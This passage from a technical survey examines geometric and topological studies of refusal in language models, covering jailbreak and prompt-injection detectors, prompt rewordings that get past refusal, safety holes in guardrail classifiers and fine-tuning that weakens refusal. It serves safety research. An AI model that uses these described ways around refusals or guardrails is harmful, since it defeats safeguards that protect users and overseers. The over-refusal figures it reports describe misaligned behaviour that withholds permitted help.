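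They estimate the local dimension at each point as m/(R − m), where R is the distance to the K-th neighbour and m is the average distance to the closer neighbours. In an evenly filled ball of d dimensions, m averages R·d/(d + 1), so the formula gives d. The five distances in the earlier example give m = 9.075 and a dimension of 9.8, close to the maximum-likelihood value of 10.1.

Adversarial prompts averaged 19.5 on this measure and benign prompts averaged 3.5. These averages may not be true dimensions, because the definition in the main text multiplies by the number of neighbours, while the pseudocode in the appendix omits this factor.

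The detector's other measure is curvature, which compares the vectors u and v of neighbouring words inside the convolutional network:

curvature = θ / (1/|u| + 1/|v|)

Here θ is the angle between the vectors in radians. An angle of 0.5 gives a curvature of 0.5 if both vectors have length 2, and a curvature of 1 if both have length 4. Curvature was at least 30% higher for adversarial prompts than for benign ones.

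A small classifier that combined both measures labelled 99.2% of 2,519 prompts correctly. Accuracy was 95% with dimension alone. Yung and colleagues compare their detector with defences such as SmoothLLM and Latent Adversarial Training, but they took the figures for those defences from the original papers, which report how often attacks succeeded against particular models. The methods were therefore not compared on the same test.

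The high accuracy is also weak evidence about refusal. Of the 1,319 adversarial prompts, 349 shared a single attack suffix, and 300 were maths problems that a model would have no reason to refuse, altered to make it answer wrongly. The network was trained only on benign datasets, so it might map unfamiliar text of any kind to a sparse part of its output space. Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the accuracy, though, because it was still 98.2% when Yung and colleagues trained on two benign datasets and tested on the other two.

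They also estimated one overall dimension from the words of each prompt. This estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with prompt length and did not separate the two classes. Viswanathan and colleagues restricted their malicious and benign prompts to a range of lengths, but the longest could still be twice as long as the shortest, so length could account for some of their accuracy too.

### Refused, executed and ignored injections

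The result that bears most directly on refusal comes from the prompt-injection data that Fay and colleagues also used for their barcodes. They grouped attacked inputs by whether the model executed the injected task, refused it or ignored it, and compared each group with clean inputs.

For each input, they took the change in activation after the model read the passage, found the 30 nearest neighbours of this difference vector, and applied principal component analysis to those neighbours. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ₃₀ are the variances along the principal directions, the local dispersion ratio is

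(λ₂ + λ₃ + … + λ₃₀) / (λ₁ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is low when one direction accounts for most of the variance.

In early layers, clean inputs generally had a higher ratio than attacked ones. Around layer 16, executed and ignored injections rose above the clean baseline, while refused injections fell below it. Fay and colleagues show this split for one Llama 3 model, and interpret it as the model using extra capacity to work out the injected instructions, with a refusal stopping that process.

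The ignored injections are a problem for this account. By Fay and colleagues' definition, the model proceeds as if an ignored injection were absent, yet the ratio still rises, as it does for executed injections. A simpler explanation is that refusals resemble one another. The injected tasks range from coding exercises to harmful questions, and the model probably refuses mostly the harmful ones, in similar words. Executed and ignored injections would be more varied, which could raise their ratio whether or not the model worked on the tasks. The matched comparison suggested earlier for barcodes would help distinguish the two explanations.

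*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives some support to the simpler explanation. It measures stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If computed from the same centred neighbours, stable rank would equal the dispersion ratio plus 1. In a small OLMo 2 model, groups of refused prompts had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers when their reference refusals began with more varied words. The pattern also appeared when Labunets trained the model to refuse a fixed set of chemistry prompts and changed only the refusals, so varied topics can't be the only cause. Similar wording in the refusals can therefore lower the stable rank without any change in the prompts.

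### A variance ratio is not a dimension

Local principal component analysis estimates dimension by counting directions. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe a common rule that counts every direction whose variance is more than 5% of the largest. Suppose one neighbourhood has two directions with variance 1, and another has one direction with variance 10 and ten with variance 1. The rule gives dimensions of 2 and 11, but both neighbourhoods have a dispersion ratio of 1.

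A low ratio does not show that a region is compact either, although Fay and colleagues call the region of refused injections "more compressed". If λ₁ is 4 and the other variances add up to 8, the ratio is 2. Raising λ₁ to 8 lowers the ratio to 1, but the total variance grows from 12 to 16. Refused injections could show this pattern if they differed from one another mainly in how strongly the model was inclined to refuse. Reporting λ₁ and the total variance separately would show which of the two changed.

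The statistical tests also provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Fay and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, and corrected for testing many layers. But they chose 30 neighbours because this gave the largest difference between clean and attacked inputs, and the correction does not account for that choice. Nearby points also share many neighbours, so their ratios are not independent observations.

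In one control, Fay and colleagues combined clean and attacked inputs, split the pool at random into two balanced halves, and still found systematic differences between the halves. Two random halves of the same pool should differ only by chance, so this result suggests a problem with the splits or with the estimate of chance variation, although Fay and colleagues take it as a sign that the ratio captures real geometry. The other controls, which split only clean or only attacked inputs, showed differences close to zero.

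### The missing estimate

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied TwoNN or the maximum-likelihood estimator separately to refused and answered prompts. Such a study would need matched groups, as a clustering comparison does, and would also have to remove near-duplicates.

It would also need many prompts. With n independent log-ratios, the standard error of an estimated dimension d is roughly d/√n. If refused prompts had a dimension of 35 and answered ones 40, the difference would be about 1.5 times its standard error with 250 prompts per group, and about three times with 1,000 per group. With 47 answered prompts, as in Xu's pilot, an estimated dimension of 40 would have a standard error of about 6, not counting any bias from the small sample.

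## Direct tests of where refusal starts and stops

Barcodes, clusters and estimates of dimension describe the activations that a particular set of prompts produced. To locate a refusal boundary, researchers have to check whether the model refuses at particular points, ideally ones they choose themselves. Such tests exist for synthetic data and image classifiers. The closest equivalents for language models are a few slices through activation space and some maps drawn over prompts.

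### A complex built from two labels

*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) introduced the labelled Čech complex, which estimates the shape of the boundary between two classes. Applied to refusal, it would keep only the activations from refused prompts that lie within distance γ of an activation from an answered prompt, then draw a ball of radius ε around each. Two points get an edge when their balls touch, three get a filled triangle when all three balls share a point, and so on. Raising ε and recording when connected pieces and holes appear and disappear produces a barcode.

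The earlier toy network, which refuses when |x| + |y| > 1, has a diamond-shaped boundary. Suppose a researcher has refused points at (1.2, 0), (0, 1.2), (−1.2, 0), (0, −1.2) and (5, 5), and answered points at (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8), (−0.8, 0) and (0, −0.8). With γ = 0.5, the complex excludes (5, 5) because no answered point is near it. The other four refused points form a square at ε ≈ 0.85, and triangles fill it at 1.2. Between those scales the complex has one piece and one loop, like the diamond. Without any answered points, the complex would exclude every refused point, so a gap that exists only because nobody wrote prompts there could not create a loop.

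Separate barcodes for the two classes do not give the same information as a barcode of the boundary between them. In an example by Ramamurthy and colleagues, one class has one piece and no loops, the other has two pieces and two loops, and the boundary has one piece and one loop.

They also prove that, given enough samples, the complex very probably has the same pieces and holes as the true boundary. The proof assumes that the boundary is smooth and does not bend too sharply or pass too close to itself. It also assumes that the classes mix only in a thin layer around the boundary and that both have samples near every part of it.

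That last condition is very hard to meet in high dimensions. For a spherical boundary of radius 1, the theorem requires samples near every patch of radius 0.086 or less. Covering a circle takes 37 such patches, but covering a sphere in ten dimensions takes more than 10 billion, and in 4,096 dimensions more than 10^4,300. The guarantee is therefore unattainable in a full activation space. Projecting the activations onto two or three directions would make the number of samples manageable, but it could mix refused and answered points that were separate before.

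The Čech version is too slow to compute in practice, so Ramamurthy and colleagues also propose a labelled Vietoris–Rips complex. It connects each point to nearby points with the opposite label, then connects points with the same label that share such a neighbour. A locally scaled variant allows longer connections where points are sparse. For two circular boundaries of different sizes in a plane, this variant showed both circles over a range of scales, whereas the unscaled version never showed them at the same scale.

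### Applying it to refusal

A study of refusal could use the method as follows.

1. Record the activation of every prompt at one layer and token position.
2. Sample several replies to each prompt, and label the prompt "refused" if most of them are refusals.
3. Build the labelled complex from the refused prompts that have an answered prompt nearby.
4. Compare its barcode with those from shuffled labels.

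No study appears to have used topological data analysis to test directly where refusal starts and stops. Malhotra and colleagues computed ordinary barcodes from clouds of 250 prompts but measured refusal on only 60 prompts, so most of their activations have no refusal label.

The second step needs care because one prompt can produce both outcomes. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled 100 replies to a single prompt with jailbreak wording, and Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B each gave a mixture of refusals and answers. The activation at the end of the prompt was the same each time, so it determines only the probability of refusal. Estimating that probability takes many replies. If a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time, labeling the prompt by the majority of 25 replies will give the wrong label about 15% of the time.

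Researchers often avoid this problem by discarding ambiguous prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* sampled 25 outputs per prompt and kept a prompt only if at least 80% were clear refusals or at least 80% were clear answers. This is sensible for computing a refusal direction, but it removes the prompts closest to the boundary, which are the most important ones for building a labelled complex.

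### Choosing which prompts to label

Recording an activation takes one pass through the model, but labelling it requires generating many replies and having a judge classify them. In *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020) designed a method for cases like this, where labelling points takes much more work than collecting them. The method links neighbouring points into a graph and labels random points until two have opposite labels. It then labels the point halfway along the shortest path between them, and repeats this on a section whose ends have opposite labels until those ends are neighbours. If a refused and an answered prompt are 64 steps apart in the graph, six more labels are enough to find a place where the path crosses the boundary.

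The method then removes that link and searches for the next crossing, so it mostly labels points near the boundary. In a test with 2,000 synthetic points and two circular boundaries, Li and colleagues matched the loop barcode of the fully labelled data using half the labels. Random labelling approached it more slowly.

The proof assumes that labels are correct, but one response wrongly labeled as refusal or compliance could send the search into the wrong half of a path. The search can also miss a narrow pocket of compliance. If a path runs from refusal through a pocket, back into refusal and finally into compliance, repeated halving finds only one of the three crossings and may never test a point inside the pocket.

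### Paths and surfaces in image classifiers

Swaminathan and Akgün tested pretrained image classifiers without using a complex of sampled points. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, along paths where the label stayed the same. They then tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region for that label. If this succeeds, the loop can shrink to a point inside the region. It succeeded for every loop they tested.

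The procedure starts with one patch between the four images and checks the label at a grid of points on it. It accepts the patch if every point has the right label, or if the four corners have the right label and lie within about half a grey level per pixel of one another. Otherwise, it splits the patch into four, uses the classifier's gradients to move new corners with the wrong label back into the region, and repeats the check on each smaller patch. If patches still fail after 14 rounds of splitting, the procedure counts the loop as unresolved.

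The test used one loop for each of 1,000 labels in each of six ImageNet classifiers, and all 6,000 loops passed. Between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops passed without any splitting, depending on the classifier. In smaller tests at other resolutions, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the procedure could not move a corner back into the region.

In smaller networks trained on CIFAR-100, all 2,000 loops passed, compared with 877 of 1,520 in untrained networks. Untrained networks predict one class for nearly every image, so Swaminathan and Akgün first subtracted each class's average score. Training alone may therefore not explain the difference.

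Another test used an artificial region with a known hole. Loops around the hole stayed unresolved when its radius was at least half a grey level. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the procedure missed the hole and accepted the surface.

A region is simply connected if it is a single piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point. The experiments support this for the sampled loops, down to the tested resolution. They are much weaker evidence about whether a refusal region encloses pockets of compliance. In three or more dimensions, a loop can slip around a sealed pocket and still shrink, so such pockets could exist even if researchers could fill every loop in the region. A loop fails to shrink only when it winds around something that extends in nearly all the other directions, like the endless prism of compliance in the earlier example with three thresholds.

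### What a language model version would need

Researchers could run a similar test for refusal by joining the activations of refused prompts with paths, inserting points from those paths into the model, and checking whether it still refuses. The main difficulty is that the last-token activation of one prompt may have a different effect when inserted into another. Researchers could keep one prompt fixed and vary only its last-token activation, but this would test the refusal region for that prompt alone. They could also vary the activations of all tokens together, but only between prompts with the same number of tokens.

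The amount of computation is another obstacle. The typical surface in the trained CIFAR-100 networks had about 8,000 patches, so checking one point per patch with 25 replies each would take 200,000 replies for one loop. The probability that a reply opens with refusal words would take much less computation and would supply the gradients for moving points back into the region. But it would measure only the opening, and a model can start with an apology and then help.

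Labels also become less reliable when activations are artificial. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared keyword matching with an independent judge on 160 replies, half of them refusals, from a model under interventions of increasing strength. Keyword matching caught only 57.5% of the refusals. At the greatest strength, the two methods agreed on 50% of replies, no better than labelling every reply an answer. Many of those replies were meaningless repetition. A test of refusal therefore needs a third label for incoherent text, because otherwise a region where the model malfunctions could be mistaken for one where it complies.

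The closest existing experiment maps how a model's layers distort activation space, not where the model's decisions change. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, passed circles and spheres of activations through several layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. They call areas with little stretching basins, which are separated by areas of strong stretching.

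One experiment took two-dimensional slices around the activations of reply tokens in Llama 3 8B, with the refusal direction as one axis and a random direction as the other. Tokens from an answer about why the sky is blue lay in one basin, and tokens from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in another. Moving only the first reply token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse the question about the sky. Later tokens then tended to fall in the refusal basin without further intervention.

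A single shift at one token can move a reply across the refusal boundary. It is less certain that the decision changes at the edge of the basin. In a parallel experiment with languages, Finlayson and colleagues checked the model's output along the path between basins and found that it switched from English to Chinese tokens. For refusal, they show only a few example replies, and the two basins could still join outside the slice.

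### Maps drawn over prompts

Other researchers vary the text of prompts, which requires no access to activations. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of 25-by-25 map of indirectness and authority as *The Defense Trilemma*. The search repeatedly altered prompts and kept the prompt in each cell that produced the most harmful reply. Two judge models scored harm from 0 to 1, and a cell counted as a failure if its score was above 0.5.

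| Model | Cells filled, out of 625 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 |
| GPT-5 mini | 452 | 0 |

In Llama 3 8B, the failures form a nearly uniform surface. In GPT-OSS-20B, they are mixed with safe cells, and Munshi and colleagues describe the pattern as fragmented. But the search left 398 cells empty for GPT-OSS-20B, so some of the apparent gaps could be places it never reached.

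The map also depends on the search method. With the same budget of 15,000 queries, PAIR, an existing attack method, filled 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B and found failures in 73 of them, or 18%, compared with 64% for the other method. Each cell keeps only its worst result, so neither percentage is the chance that a typical prompt fails.

Even a complete grid would show only a slice of the failure region, since prompts also differ in topic, length and wording. One connected region can look like two in a slice, just as a cut through the legs of an arch shows two separate patches. The grid can also hide divisions, because each cell combines all prompts with the same two scores. Failures on two unrelated topics may land in the same cells and look like one region. A low harm score can come from a refusal or from a harmless answer, so the edge of a failing patch is not a refusal boundary.

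Munshi and colleagues also call the failure regions topologically invariant under defences that rewrite prompts continuously. They derive a lower limit on the harm score after such a defence, and report that no result on Llama 3 8B violated it. If their constants refer to distances on the grid, that was guaranteed. For a failing cell next to a safe one, even the smoothest defence they tested gives a limit of

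0.5 − 6.75 × 13.14 × 0.04 ≈ −3.05

and no score can fall below 0. With that defence, which rewrote prompts according to a set of principles, only 27.3% of the failing cells still failed. Most of the others were either safe or empty afterwards, so the pattern of failures did change.

### Small changes to a refused prompt

A more local test rewords prompts that a model refuses. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) wrote 25 variants of each base prompt, for example by assigning the model a role or making the request hypothetical. Heverin tested them on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, and sorted the replies by hand into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

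GPT-4o refused 95.6% of 1,625 variants, but 27.7% of its 65 base prompts had at least one variant that it did not refuse. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 94.7% and 31.8%. Heverin concludes that testing a single wording overestimates how robust refusals are.

The failures were also concentrated, with all 71 of GPT-4o's coming from just 18 base prompts, about four each. If each variant had the same 4.4% chance of getting past refusal, about 67% of base prompts would have had at least one failure. Most base prompts thus seem to lie well inside the refusal region, with a minority near its edge. The type of request mattered more than the rewording. GPT-4o failed to refuse 16% of variants that asked for ransomware-related text, but none that asked for malware code.

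Heverin summarises the mixture of outcomes around a prompt as refusal boundary entropy:

RBE = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of replies in each of the three categories. A prompt with 25 refusals scores 0, while one with 21 refusals and 4 full answers scores 0.63 bits. The median base prompt scored 0 in both models. Pooling all variants gave 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1, out of a possible 1.585. The measure cannot distinguish mostly safe from mostly unsafe behaviour, since 4 refusals and 21 full answers would also score 0.63.

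Some of the variants also changed the request, such as by asking for a general description without operational detail. It may be reasonable for a model to answer such a variant while refusing the base prompt. Some of the changes between refusing and answering may also be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Sampling 25 replies to each unchanged base prompt would show how many.

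### Safety holes in guardrail classifiers

These tests check only sampled points, so they can miss what lies between those points. Formal verification proves a statement about every point in a region. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied it to guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful text. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each classifier converts a text to a vector x and flags it if σ(w · x + b) exceeds a threshold, where σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1.

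The researchers collected the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, aligned with the directions in which the vectors varied most. Because σ is an increasing function, the lowest score in the box is at a corner. To find it, they take the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of each coordinate with a negative weight. If the classifier flags that corner, it flags everything in the box. If not, the box contains what they call a safety hole. Every configuration they tested, with one large box or several smaller ones, had a safety hole.

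A safety hole is a part of the modelled harmful region where the classifier fails, which is different from a hole in homology. Suppose a classifier flags points with x + y > 1, and the box runs from 0 to 2 on both axes. The safety hole is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Removing it leaves a single piece without loops. The same is true in any number of dimensions, because a flat surface divides a box into two convex parts. Persistent homology would therefore not detect the safety hole as a loop or a cavity.

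Much of a high-dimensional box is also empty, so its worst corner may not correspond to any real text. Kezins and colleagues respond that some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already had scores far below the thresholds, as low as 0.002. Those failures are real, but they could be found without the boxes, by running the classifiers on the texts. The boxes also described harm poorly in the largest model, where a single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts.

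A second method replaces the box with a mixture of Gaussian distributions and calculates what share of the mixture lies above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but its accuracy on 200 test texts fell from 90% to 70.5% because it flagged many more harmless texts.

The calculation is exact because it covers only the final step of the classifier, which is linear apart from σ. A linear probe for refusal has the same form, so the method could verify that too. Verifying a chat model's own refusals would require tracking a region of activations through all the remaining layers. Existing methods approximate each layer, and in deep transformers the errors accumulate until the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

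## Persistent homology across safety fine-tuning

Models acquire a refusal boundary during training, so researchers can also study it by repeatedly recording activations for the same prompts as a model learns. Malhotra and colleagues applied persistent homology to such recordings and found that barcodes changed fastest near the start of fine-tuning. However, three of their four models refused almost nothing at any point, so most of their results concern fine-tuning in general rather than refusal.

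### Four models and three kinds of training data

The models were TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3 mini 3.8B, and Mistral 7B. Phi-3 was already instruction-tuned, or trained to follow users' requests. The other three were base models, trained only to predict text. All four were fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

Malhotra and colleagues used training data from HH-RLHF, a collection of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred. They trained each model separately on preferred replies from the helpful part, the harmless part and a mixture of both, for 12 combinations of model and objective. A preferred reply is only the better of two, so even in the harmless part it need not be a refusal.

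At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training, they recorded last-token activations for the same 750 prompts at five layers. They grouped the prompts into three clouds of 250 by type (helpful, harmful and benign), not by whether the model refused them. The main results are for the harmful prompts at the fourth of the five layers. Full training took 300 or 400 steps of 32 examples each, and extra runs saved a checkpoint every five steps early in training.

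### Wasserstein distance as a speed

To measure how fast the topology changed, the team computed the Wasserstein distance between the loop barcodes of consecutive checkpoints. It matches bars in the same way as the bottleneck distance but combines all the shifts instead of keeping only the largest. In the form given by *TopoTuner* (2026),

W_p = min (Σ s_j^p)^(1/p)

where s_j is the larger of the shifts in birth and death for pair j, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the bars. Malhotra and colleagues used p = 2.

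Suppose one checkpoint has loops from 2 to 6 and from 3 to 4, and the next has a single loop from 2 to 9. The pairing that gives the smallest distance matches the first loop to the loop from 2 to 9, a shift of 3. The second loop has no partner, so it shrinks to its midpoint, a shift of 0.5. The distance is √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04.

Many small shifts can also add up to a large distance. If 200 loops are all born at 50 and die at 52, stretching the cloud by 1% moves each death by 0.52 and gives a distance of about 7.4, although no loop has appeared or vanished. A high speed therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the cloud has gained or lost structure.

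### The early burst

In all four models, the speed rose to a peak and fell within the first few dozen steps. It peaked at about step 20 in Gemma, after some 640 training examples, and between steps 5 and 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that larger models peak earlier, though four models from different families are weak evidence for a trend.

They measured the burst as the share of total movement that occurred in the first third of training. For example, if six successive distances are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two account for 9 of 11, or 82%. As a control, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recomputed the distances, which spreads the movement evenly on average. The real order had a significantly larger early share in 11 of the 12 combinations, all except Gemma trained on helpful data (p = 0.12).

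The burst also recurred with three random seeds in TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, where each seed changed LoRA's starting values and the data order. This makes it the best-supported result in the study. But it appeared with both helpful and harmless data, so it is probably a general effect of starting to fine-tune, such as adapting to a dialogue format. A run on text unrelated to either objective would test this.

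### Three objectives with similar effects

For each run, the researchers compared barcode statistics from the start and end of training, using the same 41 statistics as Fay and colleagues. The changes under the three objectives pointed in similar directions, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.94. They differed mainly in size, and harmless data usually caused the largest change. Some similarity is expected because the mixed data contain both of the other kinds.

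During the burst, the objectives were statistically indistinguishable. Each model had nine runs, three for each of the three objectives, with different seeds. The test compared how far apart the objectives were with how far apart the groups were under every other way of sorting the runs into three groups of three. The p-values were 0.92 for Gemma, 0.93 for Mistral and 0.998 for TinyLlama.

Values this close to 1 are suspicious, because they mean that almost every random grouping separated the runs at least as well as the true one. This probably happened because runs with the same seed resemble one another. Each true group contains one run from every seed, so differences between seeds cancel out between the true groups but not between most random ones. Shuffling objectives only among runs with the same seed would be a fairer test and might detect a difference that this one missed.

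The objectives seemed to have different effects by the end of training. In Gemma, a few loop statistics differed between objectives by one to two standard deviations. But the full-length comparison had only one run for each of the three objectives. A permutation test was impossible because relabelling the runs doesn't change the distances between them. Repeating the full runs with new seeds would show whether the differences are larger than the usual variation between runs.

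### Opposite changes in entropy

The persistence entropy of the H0 bars, which is higher when bar lengths are more even, fell in the three base models during fine-tuning and rose in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the direction of change depends more on a model's starting state than on its size. Phi-3 was the only instruction-tuned model, though, so its architecture or original training data could equally explain the difference. Fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would separate these explanations.

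Other measures of spread can rise while H0 entropy falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, the same general kind of training. Effective rank estimates how many directions the variance of last-token activations occupies. The two results are compatible because a cloud can spread into more directions while the gaps between its points become less even. "Compression", the word Malhotra and colleagues use for the fall in entropy, should therefore not be read as a loss of dimensions.

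### What happened to refusal

The three base models refused about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout. That is only one or two of the 60 prompts scored, which the researchers treat as noise. Any changes in those models' barcodes therefore can't be evidence that the models learned to refuse.

Base models can refuse harmful prompts. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) found that the same base version of Mistral 7B refused 15.6% of harmful prompts from another dataset, and base Llama 3 8B refused 48%. The low rates in the fine-tuning study may therefore depend partly on its prompts and on how it scored replies, which it cut off at 64 tokens.

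In Phi-3, refusal rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the objective. Phi-3 is the only model in which topology and refusal both clearly changed, but it is also the only one without repeated seeds. With 60 prompts, the 40% figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Phi-3's rising H0 entropy might be related to its refusals, but three single runs aren't enough to establish that.

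A more sensitive measure of behavioural speed, which compares the next-token probabilities of consecutive checkpoints, did detect change in the base models. In five of nine runs, topological speed peaked one checkpoint, or five steps, before behavioural speed. In the other four, they peaked together. This is weak evidence that topology changes first, because the lead was never more than one checkpoint and the runs were too similar to count as nine independent cases.

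Malhotra and colleagues also trained a classifier on the barcode statistics, and by steps 50 to 100 it could distinguish the runs even where refusal was flat. They call this hidden progress, but some difference in activations is unsurprising because training on different data changes a model's weights in different ways. The difference would count as progress towards refusal only if it predicted which runs later refused more.

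### Comparison with simpler measures

The researchers computed three simpler measures from the same clouds: the movement of the average activation (centroid drift), the total variance and the average distance between pairs of points. All three detected the burst. In Gemma, centroid drift and variance fell back to their lowest levels by about step 35, while the Wasserstein speed stayed higher. Phi-3 showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that persistent homology captures continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss.

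A less interesting explanation is that the simpler measures average over prompts. Suppose all 250 activations first move one unit in the same direction, and later each moves half a unit in its own random direction. Centroid drift falls from 1 to about 0.03 because the later movements mostly cancel, even though each activation still moves half as far as before. The Wasserstein distance adds up the sizes of shifts in many bars, which don't cancel, so it could stay high even if the later movement were random.

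The comparison does not include the average distance each prompt's activation moves between checkpoints. If that distance also stays high after step 35, topology may not be needed to explain the longer-lasting signal. So far, persistent homology has added a measure that stays sensitive for longer, but the researchers have not been able to connect any piece or loop to refusal.

### Following refusal by other means

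Later work has tracked refusal itself through training, but without persistent homology. Labunets compared five released versions of OLMo 2 1B, from the base model to the final chat model. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and ablating its difference-of-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction. In later versions, the direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's, but ablating it removed more refusals than it had after supervised fine-tuning.

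The study also explains how training could create such a direction. When a refusal is meant to start with token r, training on that first token pushes the last-layer activation along

w_r − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the output vector of token k and p_k is the probability the model currently gives it. If every refusal starts with "I", all the prompts share the same w_r and receive a similar push. At layer 7, the main axis of the simulated updates had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so this explains part of the direction but not all of it.

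*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar history for the larger OLMo 3 7B. The base model's direction for separating refused from answered requests had a cosine of 0.155 with the final refusal direction, about twice the level expected by chance. That cosine barely changed over 13 late pretraining checkpoints. By contrast, the directions representing moral content formed during pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees.

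Yu and colleagues instead tracked refusal circuits, sets of under 1% of a model's MLP neurons that produce refusals on their own. As they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse, the overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints. The circuits changed faster as training went on, unlike the barcodes, which changed most at the start. But independent searches at a single checkpoint found circuits with an overlap of only 0.26, so some of the apparent change may come from the search method. Repeating the search without further training would measure that effect.

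Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and tracked its concept cone. As training progressed, the activations of harmful prompts aligned less with the original cone, and the cone itself rotated. The attack success rate rose at about the same pace as these changes.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a fixed linear probe to fine-tuned versions of eight models. The probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts at the request itself. At the last token of the chat template, the separation shrank more in every version with weakened refusal than in any version of the same model that kept refusing. The size of the drop was not comparable between models, so a geometric measure may need to be calibrated separately for each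 one.

### A design that could show refusal being learned

Repeating the barcode study would first require training data that teach refusal. Low-rank fine-tuning can teach it. When Yu and colleagues used this method to train Llama 3 8B on explicit refusals, the attack success rate on one test fell from 50.3% to 17.0%, and over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 18.8%. Frequent checkpoints from such a run would cover the period when both refusals and over-refusals appear. The five released OLMo 2 versions are easier to obtain but too few to locate a burst.

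The choice of point cloud matters just as much. If training mainly shifts harmful prompts in the same direction, as the first-token account suggests, the distances between them hardly change, so a barcode of harmful prompts alone would barely change either. A combined cloud of refused and answered prompts could show the shift, because the two groups would move apart and the last H0 bars would lengthen. Centroid drift would detect the same movement, so persistent homology would add information only if it also revealed extra components or loops.

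Every prompt would also need a new label at every checkpoint, because prompts would switch from answered to refused as the model learned. A barcode of the refused prompts could then change simply because the set of refused prompts had changed. Following a fixed set of prompts that all switch during training would avoid this.

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for the controls, using a simpler task. The researchers trained small networks on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks first memorised their training examples and solved new ones only much later. In the transformer, the longest loop in the cloud of learned number vectors grew from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 as accuracy on new examples rose. When they shuffled at least 20% of the training labels, the transformer never learned the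 rule, and the link between loops and accuracy largely disappeared.

The equivalent for refusal would be to assign the same refusals to random prompts, so that the model couldn't learn which requests to refuse. Barcode changes that appeared only with the correct pairing would be much better evidence about the refusal boundary. Even then, the topology might not give early warning. In the transformer of Tang and colleagues, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the barcode did. The circular structure of their task also lets researchers predict a loop in advance, while no theory predicts a particular shape for refusal.

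The results might also depend on the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal in three models and found that training on written reasoning consistently produced a distinct internal computation. The paper compared finished models, so it is still unknown whether the methods also differ during training.

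## Using shape measurements to steer or train models

The fine-tuning studies measured activations but did not use the results to guide training. Other researchers have used such measurements to choose an intervention or constrain training. Most of their methods use directions and subspaces rather than topology, and the one that uses barcodes deals with ambiguous questions, not harmful ones.

### Steering by similar barcodes

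A model should ask for clarification or abstain when a question is badly posed, for instance because it omits a necessary date. In TIPS, Jiang and colleagues treat the tokens of one question at a single layer as a point cloud, project it onto fewer dimensions, and summarise its barcode with seven numbers. Three describe H0: the mean bar length, the normalised persistence entropy, and the share of total length in the five longest bars. The other four describe H1: the total bar length and the longest bar length, both divided by the cloud's diameter, the normalised persistence entropy, and whether there are any loops.

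A logistic regression on these numbers classified questions in eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. On AmbigQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions, the regression averaged 78.60, compared with 75.51 for a probe on seven individual coordinates of the activation. On CLAMBER, which has one clear class and eight kinds of problem, the regression averaged 39.44 and the probe 36.64.

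The barcodes did not consistently do better. On AmbigQA, the coordinate probe beat them in three of the eight models, by more than five points in Ministral 14B. On CLAMBER, asking the two Gemma models to classify the question gave about 44, compared with 37 for the barcodes. The coordinate probe was also limited to seven inputs to match the seven descriptors, so the comparison does not show that barcodes beat an ordinary probe on the whole activation.

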